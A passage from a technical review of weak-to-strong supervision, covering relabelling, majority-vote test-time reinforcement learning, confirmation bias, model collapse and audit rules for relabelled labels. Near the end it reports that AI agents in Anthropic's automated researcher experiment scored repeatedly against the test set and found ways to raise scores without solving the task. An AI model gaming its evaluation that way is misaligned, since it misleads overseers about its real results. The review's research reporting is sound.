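| Right final answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Right final answer and sound steps | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

The figures are for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics. The step checks gave the best result with a third fewer solutions than the answer key alone, so a larger training set can't explain their advantage. Training-set size may explain part of the gap between the first two rows, since the unchecked model trained on about a sixth as many solutions in the first round as the model with the answer key. The key added less than one might expect, since training on the model's own majority votes without it reached 85.1%, though 78% of the model's samples on those problems were already right before training.

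The step checks are also looser than their description suggests. A solution passes the arithmetic check if at least 80% of its calculations are right. Roughly a fifth of the solutions contained no calculation that the program could read, and those passed automatically. The results come from one model and one set of training problems, so they do not establish how well the method would work with others.

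The three reasoning checks don't need an answer key, so an operator with unreliable labels could run them on any solution that contains arithmetic. Zhang always combined them with the key, so it's unknown how well they would work alone.

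## How the supervisor's errors are reinforced

A program can detect a false calculation, but it has no comparable way to detect a supervisor's preference for longer answers. The student can also learn this preference easily, because it applies to every topic and the student can judge length without understanding the answer. Relabelling can then produce labels that always favour the longer answer, even if the original labels only tended to.

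### The path of one repeated error

Suppose a supervisor picks the better answer in each of 1,000 pairs. In 600 pairs the two answers are about equally long, and the supervisor picks correctly in 540 of them. Its 60 mistakes are random. In the other 400 pairs, one answer is much longer. The longer answer is better in 240 of these, and the supervisor always picks it. The shorter answer is better in the other 160, but the supervisor picks it only 40 times.

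The longer answer therefore wins 360 of the 400 uneven pairs. A student that judges these pairs by length alone will give the longer answer a probability of about 0.9. If it then writes hard labels, it will choose the longer answer in every pair and overwrite the 40 labels that favoured the shorter one, all of which were correct. The student may also correct 50 of the 60 scattered mistakes.

| Kind of pair | Right labels before | Right labels after one round |
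|---|---|---|
| Similar length | 540 of 600 | 590 of 600 |
| Longer answer is better | 240 of 240 | 240 of 240 |
| Longer answer is worse | 40 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| All pairs | 820 of 1,000 | 830 of 1,000 |

Accuracy has risen from 82% to 83%, so the round passes the break-even test. But the labels are now wrong for every pair in which the longer answer is worse. The next student trains on 400 uneven pairs, and the longer answer wins in all of them. The old labels kept the first student's confidence at about 0.9, but training on the new ones pushes the second student's confidence ever closer to 1. Further rounds are unlikely to undo the mistake, because no label in the dataset contradicts it.

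Soft labels would keep the preference at 0.9 instead of strengthening it, but they would still lose the information in the 40 exceptions, because the student gives all 400 pairs the same probability. Keeping only the labels on which student and supervisor agree would be worse, because it would remove only the 40 exceptions, which are right, and keep the 120 wrong labels.

Real student models can also distinguish good answers from bad ones to some extent, so they may identify some of the 160 bad long answers as bad. Whether they keep doing so depends partly on how long they train on the supervisor's labels.

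### Falling accuracy within one pass through the data

A student can overfit to a weak supervisor without seeing any example twice, because the same kind of error recurs in new examples. Overfitting usually means that a model has memorised examples it has seen many times. Burns and colleagues observed overfitting to the supervisor on the ChatGPT preference data. When supervisor and student were close in size, the student's accuracy typically rose throughout training. When the gap was larger, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch (one full pass through the training data).

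Stopping training when performance against ground truth was highest raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference data and about 15 on the language tasks. These gains are slightly overstated, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck.

An operator without ground truth can set some weak labels aside and stop training when the student predicts them best. On the language tasks, this was about 10 points of PGR worse than stopping by ground truth, and captured only around a third of the possible gain. This may be because a student that has learned the supervisor's errors can match the held-out weak labels better than an accurate student. In the length example, a student that always picks the longer answer matches 360 of the 400 weak labels on uneven pairs, while one that always picks the better answer matches only 280.

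The confidence loss reduced the problem. On the language tasks, when the gap between supervisor and student was large, using ground-truth labels to decide when to stop training beat using weak labels by about 15 points with ordinary training, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

### Agreement as a sign of copying

Agreement between student and supervisor measures copying more directly. Burns and colleagues found that, after ordinary training, agreement was high on all three kinds of task and at all model sizes, and was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

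As with the linear classifiers, a student that agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right must share some of its mistakes, and the difference is the minimum number shared. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 80. Even if the student agrees with all 70 right answers, the other 10 agreements must be shared mistakes. If it agrees with only 60 of the right answers, it shares 20 mistakes. A student can also share mistakes when its agreement is below the supervisor's accuracy. For example, a student that agrees on 65 questions could be agreeing with 50 right answers and 15 wrong ones.

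The earlier finding that larger students copy fewer errors is surprising, because they have more capacity to fit whatever labels they receive. The trend appeared without early stopping and was strongest on the questions that the supervisor got wrong. It also held when the researchers measured cross-entropy, which accounts for the student's confidence, instead of counting matching answers. They suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit, at least with the limited data used in fine-tuning.

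The confidence loss lowered the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly where the supervisor was wrong. In a handful of its most successful cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the supervisor's.

### More epochs and better calibration

A student's agreement with its supervisor rises if training continues long enough. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two families of small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. The smallest model in each family learned from correct labels to pick the less harmful of two replies. It then labelled 4,000 new pairs for three larger students.

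As the students trained for more epochs, their accuracy fell towards that of their supervisors. The largest GPT-2 student ended up below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have matched that figure, so this one must have made some mistakes that the supervisor did not.

The student's calibration improved as its accuracy fell. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Larger students tended to have higher calibration errors, while the two supervisors had low ones, of 0.042 and 0.049. Longer training brought the students' calibration errors down towards the supervisors' levels. An operator who tracked only calibration would therefore have seen steady improvement and missed the loss of accuracy.

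Yao and colleagues explain both movements with bounds based on the disagreement d, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predicted probabilities. This is zero when the predictions are identical. For two possible answers, their calibration bound amounts to:

difference in calibration error ≤ √(1 − e^(−d))

If d is 0.01, the student's calibration error can differ from the supervisor's by up to 0.10. If d falls to 0.0001, the limit is 0.01. Similarly, the two models' losses on the true labels can differ by at most a constant times √d. Ordinary training on weak labels makes d smaller, so it also lowers the limit on how much the student can outperform its supervisor.

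A student that disagrees with its supervisor can become worse as well as better. For regression, Yao and colleagues prove that the student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount the two still disagree. The basic version of the proof assumes that the student's pretrained representation already allows it to fit the truth exactly, and that the student learns a function from a restricted class, such as linear functions. This guarantee does not cover the GPT-2 student that performed worse than its supervisor.

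### A second student that did worse than the first

In the length example, relabelling improved the average but made one error universal. With real errors, it can also lower the average. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, trained Qwen1.5 models on eight datasets at once, including school mathematics, science questions, logical reasoning and planning. The models had 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and each except the largest supervised the next size up.

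The first students beat their supervisors on average. Each then relabelled its training data, and a second student of the same size was trained on the new labels. At all three sizes, the second student got fewer answers right than the first. Mixing the supervisor's labels with the first student's worked better than using the student's labels alone, but no better than using the original weak labels.

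Zhou and colleagues attribute this reinforcement to overconfidence and a lack of variety. The first student got some questions wrong that its supervisor had answered correctly, even though those correct answers were in its training data. Relabelling the data with the student's predictions removes such answers, and the new labels mostly repeat what the student has already learned. This account fits the results, but the evidence for overconfidence comes from which questions each model got right, so other causes remain possible.

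The result differs from that of Das and colleagues, who achieved gains by retraining on predicted labels when the original errors were random. It is closer to EleutherAI's result, in which two rounds with real supervisors' errors brought no consistent improvement.

When Zhou and colleagues replaced the mathematics labels with those of a smaller, less accurate supervisor, the student got worse at mathematics, but its results on the other tasks hardly changed. This limits the harm from a supervisor that is weak in one subject. It also means an average over eight subjects can hide a serious decline in one.

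Their remedy goes back to the weak labels and tries to select the good ones:

1. The student trains on the weak labels and relabels the data.
2. A reward model, which starts as a copy of the pretrained student, learns to accept answers on which supervisor and student agree. It learns to reject the student's answers where they disagree.
3. The reward model filters the supervisor's labels.
4. A new student trains first on all the weak labels and then on the selected ones.

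With the smallest supervisor, this raised PGR from about 30% to about 50%. The selected labels were more accurate than the full set from either the supervisor or the student. Skipping the first stage of step 4 gave worse results, so even the less accurate labels were useful. The improvement was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter student, which had less to gain. In another test, with supervisors of up to 32 billion parameters and students of up to 72 billion, PGR stayed above 30%.

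The reward model has the same weakness as the agreement filter because it also uses agreement as a sign of truth. In the length example, it would learn to accept the 120 shared errors and reject the student's 50 corrections of the scattered mistakes.

### Training on the model's own majority vote

A model can also produce labels by taking a vote among its own answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in test-time reinforcement learning, where the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Training then uses 32 of the 64 answers. Those that match the label get a reward of 1, the rest get 0, and the model becomes more likely to give the rewarded answer. It votes again each time it returns to the question.

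Majority-vote training has no separate supervisor, but it shows what happens when a model's only feedback is how well its own answers agree. This applies to bootstrapping because a student that has already learned a supervisor's mistake would give that mistake as its majority answer.

The average gains were large. The table shows accuracy, before and after training, on two mathematics competitions (AIME and AMC), a broader set of competition problems (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

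| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

In one run on AMC, the average accuracy of the model's single answers ended more than 20 points above that of its first majority vote. A model that only learned to repeat the answers from that vote would have matched its accuracy. Zuo and colleagues attribute the gain partly to repeating the vote during training, since a better model produces better labels for the next step. On MATH-500, the result was close to that of reinforcement learning with the correct answers.

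Some of the gain may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, so something other than difficulty was lowering its score. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its average response had shrunk from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the model may have learned to finish its answers within the limit. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose by only 16.8 points, to 39.2%. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method fails when a model has too little knowledge about the questions for its votes to help.

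Training on majority-vote labels can work even when most of the labels are wrong, because a wrong answer that differs from a wrong label still correctly earns a reward of 0. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B on AIME, only 37% of the first labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The most common answer accounted for only 16.6% of responses, and most of the others were wrong in different ways.

The percentage of correct rewards can be misleading on a single question. Suppose 11 of 64 responses give the same wrong answer, 4 give the right one, and 49 give various other wrong answers. If the shared wrong answer becomes the label, the 11 responses that give it are rewarded and the 4 right ones are not. The other 49 correctly get no reward, so 77% of the rewards are correct. Training then discourages the 49 scattered errors, but it also discourages the right answer and encourages only the wrong answer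 used as the label.

### When a false majority takes over

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes a cycle in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded, so its share of the vote grows each round.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time, and the wrong answer wins every vote. If each training step multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 1.5, then after ten steps the model gives the wrong answer about 98% of the time. Its responses are far more consistent, but its accuracy on the question has fallen from 40% to about 1.5%.

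Taking more votes would not help here. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) divides the error in a majority vote into sampling variation, which arises because a limited number of responses may misrepresent what the model usually answers, and the bias that remains when the model's most common answer is wrong. More responses reduce the sampling variation and so make the wrong answer more certain to win. In the example, the right answer would win the first vote about 30% of the time with 64 responses, but only about 4% of the time with 1,000.

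Wang and colleagues point out that identifying the bias generally requires information from outside the model. Their method therefore deals with sampling variation, by making smaller updates on questions where the vote looks unreliable. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 tests.

An average can hide the problems on which a model gets worse. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training. In their main analysis, models got worse on 21.6% of problems, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Another 44.5% were solved from the start and stayed solved, and the models mostly became more consistent on these. The pattern varied widely between models, as the MATH-500 results show.

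| Model | Problems that got worse | Problems newly learned | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

Llama's average rose by 8 points even though it did worse on more than half of the problems, so it must have improved by at least 18 points on average on the rest. Most of that improvement came from answering more reliably on problems it could already solve. Qwen3 suffered little damage because its majority answer was already right on most problems.

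On the problems that Llama got worse at or never solved, the right answer won about 58% of votes early in training and almost none in the final third. Lin and colleagues found that when performance on a problem got worse, it rarely recovered. Once nearly every response repeats the same wrong answer, there are hardly any right answers left to reward.

One proposed warning sign is the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. The flip rate rose while several answers were competing and then dropped, and test accuracy began to fall only after the drop. For Llama, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of responses while the flip rate was high, but in only 3.3% after it had dropped.

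However, a low flip rate is ambiguous, because votes also settle when a model converges on the right answer. Lin and colleagues therefore treat problems differently if the majority changed often before settling. Their method reduces the reward while the majority is unstable and gives a small reward to any non-majority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Once a contested problem has settled, the method skips some updates on it. Compared with plain majority-vote training, average accuracy over four tests rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5 and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3. The share of problems that got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0% for Llama.

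The most striking reported result is Qwen2.5's improvement on AIME 2025 from 15.6% to 24.1%, a relative gain of 54%. The test has 30 problems, so the gain is between two and three problems. None of the method's signals can distinguish a correct settled answer from a wrong one. The method helps most when a model initially solves a problem between 30% and 70% of the time.

Other methods use more information than the majority answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards every minority answer, including correct ones, and that the majority may reflect a systematic bias. Using all the answers can preserve a correct minority, but they still come from the same biased model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds outside evidence by checking answers with tools, which can stop a popular false answer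 from winning, but only on tasks that allow such checks.

### Confirmation bias and model collapse

Researchers in semi-supervised learning, where only some examples have labels, call this kind of feedback confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes how a network overfits to its own incorrect labels. Using a mistaken prediction as a training target makes the network more confident in it and less likely to change it later.

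"Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning" reports two effective ways to keep a network from reinforcing its own mistakes when it trains on its own predictions. One is mixup, which trains the network on blends of two examples and their labels, making its predictions less confident. The other is to include a minimum number of examples with their original labels in every training batch. In the paper's setting those labels are correct, so they keep contradicting the network's mistakes. A weak supervisor's labels can contradict the student's new mistakes but not the ones it learned from the supervisor.

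A related problem is model collapse, which Ye and colleagues suspected when they replaced demonstrations without a judge. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) describes how rare cases disappear first. A limited sample contains few or no examples of them, so a model trained on it produces fewer, and the next model, trained on that output, produces fewer still. This can happen even if the original data contain no mistakes. Under weak supervision, the rare cases may include the exceptions that would have shown a rule to be false.

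Whether collapse occurs depends greatly on what happens to the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* with language models and other generators. The models moved towards collapse when each generation's new data replaced the old data, but avoided it when the new data was added to everything collected so far.

A simple calculation explains the difference. Suppose the first model estimates an average from 100 real measurements. It generates 100 artificial measurements around its estimate, the second model estimates the average from those, and so on. Each generation adds a sampling error as large as the first, so the tenth model's expected squared error is 10 times the first model's. If every model instead uses all the measurements so far, the new ones count for half of the data in the second generation, a third in the third, and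 a tenth in the tenth. The expected squared error after t generations is then:

first model's error × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/t²)

By the tenth generation this is 1.55 times the original error, and it can never exceed 1.65 times, however long the process continues.

That limit applies only to errors that later models add. If the first 100 measurements came from a scale that reads two kilograms too high, every later estimate would also be two kilograms too high on average, with or without the old data. Similarly, in the length example, keeping the supervisor's labels would preserve the 40 that contradict the preference for longer answers, but it would also keep the 120 wrong ones.

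## Testing the result and deciding when to stop

A student can score higher after relabelling for reasons unrelated to the new labels, such as more data, more training, a better labeller or a better prompt. Each of these comparisons rules out one of those reasons.

| Compare the relabelled student with | Explanation this rules out |
|---|---|
| The same model zero-shot, with a good prompt | The student could already do the task |
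| The same model trained once on the weak labels | Ordinary training would have done as well |
| One direct step from the best available supervisor | The gain came from a better labeller, and the chain added nothing |
| The same model trained on ground truth for equally many examples | The student looks close to its ceiling only because the ceiling model had less data |
| Plain training with equal compute | The gain came from longer training or from averaging several models |
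| Plain training with equally many fresh examples | The gain came from seeing new inputs |

The zero-shot baseline is easy to set too low. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put examples with random labels into the prompt. These labels carry no information about the right answers, yet four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on school mathematics and about 13 on questions about common misconceptions. Prompts like these recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of a prompt with many correct examples. An operator should therefore try a random-label prompt before crediting any relabelling method with a gain.

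Burns and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven language tasks. For their largest student models, a prompt with five correct examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

The student's zero-shot score can also be lower than its supervisor's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by training on labels from a supervisor with 70%. It explores complementary knowledge as the explanation, where each model is right about some questions that the other gets wrong.

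Plain training and relabelling need the same rule for choosing which version of the student to test. Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce internal coherence maximization on the task of comparing replies. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the method had labelled all 256 examples. They considered it unfair to report the peak because nobody could have found it without trusted labels.

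The comparison with ground-truth labels depends on the size of the training set. With fewer than 3,000 examples, several of the simple methods came close to training on correct labels. With sets more than ten times larger, correct labels added about 10 points. Most of the simple methods gained nothing from the extra data, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy when they generated new labels between training steps.

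If the test data differ from the training data, a second model trained on correct labels, this time from the training domain, helps to show how much of the loss comes from the weak labels. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares weakly supervised reward models with one trained on correct labels from the test domain. Students trained in the ordinary way on weak labels from another domain were 6.37 points behind. A student trained on correct labels from that other domain would have been 5.22 points behind, so the weak labels accounted for only 1.15 points of the gap.

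### Checking only the labels that changed

A label that a round leaves unchanged is as right or wrong as it was before, so any change in the dataset's accuracy must come from the changed labels. An operator with few trusted answers should therefore use them to check the changed labels.

Suppose a two-answer dataset has 10,000 labels and a round changes 1,000 of them. A trusted checker answers a random 200 of the changed questions without seeing either label. The new label is right in 120 cases, or 60%. In the other 80, the old label was right. The estimated gain is:

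gain = share changed × (share of changes that are right − share that are wrong)

The estimated gain is 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on the 60% is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200), or 6.8 points. Multiplying this by 2 × 0.10 gives a margin of about 1.4 points on the gain, so the interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 3.4 points.

A random sample of 200 examples from the whole dataset would include only about 20 changed labels, and the margin of error would be about 4.4 points. Matching the targeted check's margin would take about 2,000 trusted answers.

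With more than two possible answers, the operator has to compare the checker's answer with both the old and new labels. To calculate the gain in label accuracy, the operator subtracts the share of changes that spoiled a correct label from the share that corrected a wrong one, then multiplies the difference by the share of all labels that changed.

An operator can also compare two students on fresh inputs by checking only those on which the students disagree. The comparison is worth doing because better labels do not always produce a better student. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, ran two versions of a heart-monitoring model on 4,302 recordings, and experts checked only the 307 on which the versions disagreed.

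Disagreements between two models show which is better more reliably than they show how accurate either one is. Based on earlier tests, Musgrove and colleagues assumed that the old version correctly cleared 72.7% of the recordings without the heart condition, and they used the disagreements to estimate 87.5% for the new one. On a second, fully checked set from other patients, the old version scored 81.4% and the new one 88.9%. If the old version had also scored 81.4% on the first set, the same disagreements would have implied 96.2% for the new one.

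Whether the shortcut works also depends on the measure. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example in which two classifiers disagree on three of ten items and one of them is right on two of the three. That classifier is more accurate, but either could have the higher F1 score, depending on the true labels of the items on which they agree. In their main tests, even after all the disagreements had correct labels, either model could still lead by at least 0.01 in about a fifth of pairs on average. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need* (2026), labelling the disagreements identified the most accurate model in all 108 conditions, but never settled the choice on a measure that also depends on the models' confidence.

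### When to run another round

If a round's changes were no better than coin tosses, the lead of right changes over wrong ones would average zero, with a standard deviation of √n for n checks. A lead of more than 2√n would rarely happen by luck. With 200 checks, that means a lead of more than 28, so 115 right against 85 wrong is enough. The example's 120 against 80 is a lead of 40, so it passes. When there are more than two possible answers, n counts only the checks in which either the old or the new label was right.

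The operator also needs to decide on the smallest gain that would justify the cost of a round. The procedure after each round is then:

1. Check a fresh random sample of the labels that changed in this round.
2. If right changes lead by more than 2√n, accept the new labels. Otherwise keep the old ones for now.
3. Calculate the upper end of the interval for the gain. If it is below the smallest worthwhile gain, stop.
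4. If it is higher and the new labels passed, run another round.
5. If it is higher but they did not pass, check more of the changed labels, up to a limit set in advance. If they still do not pass, keep the old labels and stop.

Suppose the smallest worthwhile gain is 1 point. A second round changes 300 of the 10,000 labels, and 80 of 150 checked changes are right. Right changes outnumber wrong ones by only 10, short of the required lead of 24.5, so the operator keeps the labels from the first round. The operator also stops there, because the estimated gain is 0.2 points and even the upper end of the interval, about 0.7, is below 1 point. A round that changes fewer than 100 labels needs no check, because it could not add a full point even if every change were right.

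The limit in step 5 matters because an operator who keeps checking until the lead is large enough will eventually accept some useless rounds. Trying many thresholds for a label filter causes the same problem. The trusted answers should also stay out of training, or the next student's agreement with them will be weak evidence about the other labels.

This rule depends on later rounds adding less than earlier ones, which is often but not always true. The combined rule in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, for example, outperformed the alternatives only in later rounds. An operator using a method like that could set a minimum number of rounds and keep every version of the labels in case the later ones are worse.

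### Errors that student and supervisor share

Auditing the changed labels does not show how many of the original errors remain. Suppose that in the first round above, 600 changes were corrections and 400 were new mistakes. If 8,000 of the original labels were right, 1,400 of the original errors remain, compared with 400 if 9,000 were right. Label accuracy rises by 2 points in both cases, and checking all 1,000 changes would not distinguish them, because the remaining original errors are in labels on which the student and supervisor agree.

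Such errors are common among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

Adding more models as checkers may help little because they may make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

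To find shared errors, someone has to check a second random sample, drawn from the unchanged labels. If 31 of 200 are wrong, the 9,000 unchanged labels contain about 1,400 errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 950 to 1,850. Reading the 31 mistakes may be more useful than counting them, since they could all involve sarcasm or long answers. The checker needs more time or knowledge than the original supervisor had, because otherwise both may make the same mistake.

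Standard test sets can hide this problem because they rarely contain a tempting alternative to the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added such alternatives in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. One of their methods was a form of relabelling in which the model's answers from one round become labelled examples in the next round's prompt.

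When the prompt in a mathematics test stated that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. In another test, the models judged whether public statements were factually correct, but nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so the size of the effect on a trained student is unknown. They warn that without ground truth, such a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

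### Anthropic's automated experiment

Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train a student on weak labels in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B and the student was Qwen3 4B. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The researchers took the training data from two collections of rated replies, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested students on held-out examples from both and on two other benchmarks.

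Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods: training on all the weak labels, training on the confident ones, starting from the student's zero-shot answers, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

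The researchers describe five of the agents' methods, none of which is the one that scored 0.97. Two of the five relabel the data.

| Method | PGR | Use of the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| CCS + Evolution Strategy | 0.93 | Samples reliable-looking examples more often, then rewards the student for confident, consistent answers |
| EM Posterior | 0.78 | Relabels by combining weak labels with the student's predictions |
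| Overlap Density | 0.75 | Keeps the half of the examples that best fit the student's representations |
| MDL Curriculum | 0.68 | Trains on the supervisor's confident labels first, then on all of them |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Relabels with held-out predictions, then softens those that the student learned least from |

EM Posterior first prompts the untrained student to compare each pair of replies, using several prompts and both orders. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of example and uses Bayes' rule to combine the student's prediction with the supervisor's label. Suppose the student gives the first reply an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks the second. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on similar pairs, the new label gives the first reply a 73% chance. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the new label gives it a 31% chance.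 EM Posterior trains the student on these labels and uses its new predictions to update the reliability estimates and the labels, twice in all.

This avoids relying on a single error rate, which limited the rule in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*. But the method has no ground-truth labels, so it estimates the supervisor's reliability from the student's predictions. Where the student is confidently wrong, the method may attribute the error to the supervisor.

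The comparison between agents and researchers was unequal. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The researchers acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, used to choose methods as well as measure them. The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the intended problem. The method that reached 0.93 averaged 16 trained students, so a fair baseline would average 16 students trained the plain way.

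Tests on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applied two of the agents' methods to checking mathematics solutions and computer code, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method achieved PGRs of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker for code.

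The last test used a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and data on which chat replies people find more helpful. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe the method used here as the agents' most effective, but the research post identifies it as EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment. The failed transfer is therefore direct evidence about relabelling, while the method that scored 0.97 remains untested on a production model.

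Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute the result to the weakness of the untrained model's preferences between replies, which were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model for a one-word choice, and suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner later asked agents to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks can already measure (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*).

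### From small models to human supervisors

A gain that holds up in all these comparisons may still be smaller when the supervisor is a person. Burns and colleagues noted that human errors are easier to copy than a weak model's, and that their test tasks had already been seen in pretraining. Both differences probably make their results look better than they would with human supervisors.

Alignment theorists call a model that copies human errors a "human simulator", because it gives the answer a person would give instead of its own best prediction. Larger students tend to copy fewer errors, but this tendency could weaken or reverse when the labels come from humans.

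Easier imitation would also make the stopping rule harder to interpret. A student changes few labels if it imitates its supervisor well or if the labels are nearly all correct, and an operator following the rule would stop early in either case. The operator can distinguish the two cases only by checking the sample of unchanged labels.

Burns and colleagues think the pretraining text very likely included simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of their test sets. A superhuman model might instead learn an ability through reinforcement learning, without reading an example of it.

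Burns and colleagues suspect that seeing the tasks in pretraining helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning. If they are right, the zero-shot baseline is inflated even more than the trained student's score. The experiments would then overstate how well weak supervision works overall, but understate how much training improves on a good prompt.

Some experiments avoid part of the problem. The image classifiers supervised by AlexNet had seen no class labels in pretraining and still outperformed their supervisor. Ye and colleagues used real human errors, but on everyday instructions that people can judge fairly well. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise today's strongest models, to see whether the results resemble those from small-model supervisors.

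The author-gender task in the coherence study by Wen and colleagues comes closer to testing a model that knows more than its supervisors. Five annotators labelled 48 training examples with 53.8% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Prompting the model with their labels did not bring out its full ability, although it could reach about 80% accuracy with its own labels. The task uses blog posts, which are a common kind of text, so even this task does not test knowledge that was absent from pretraining.
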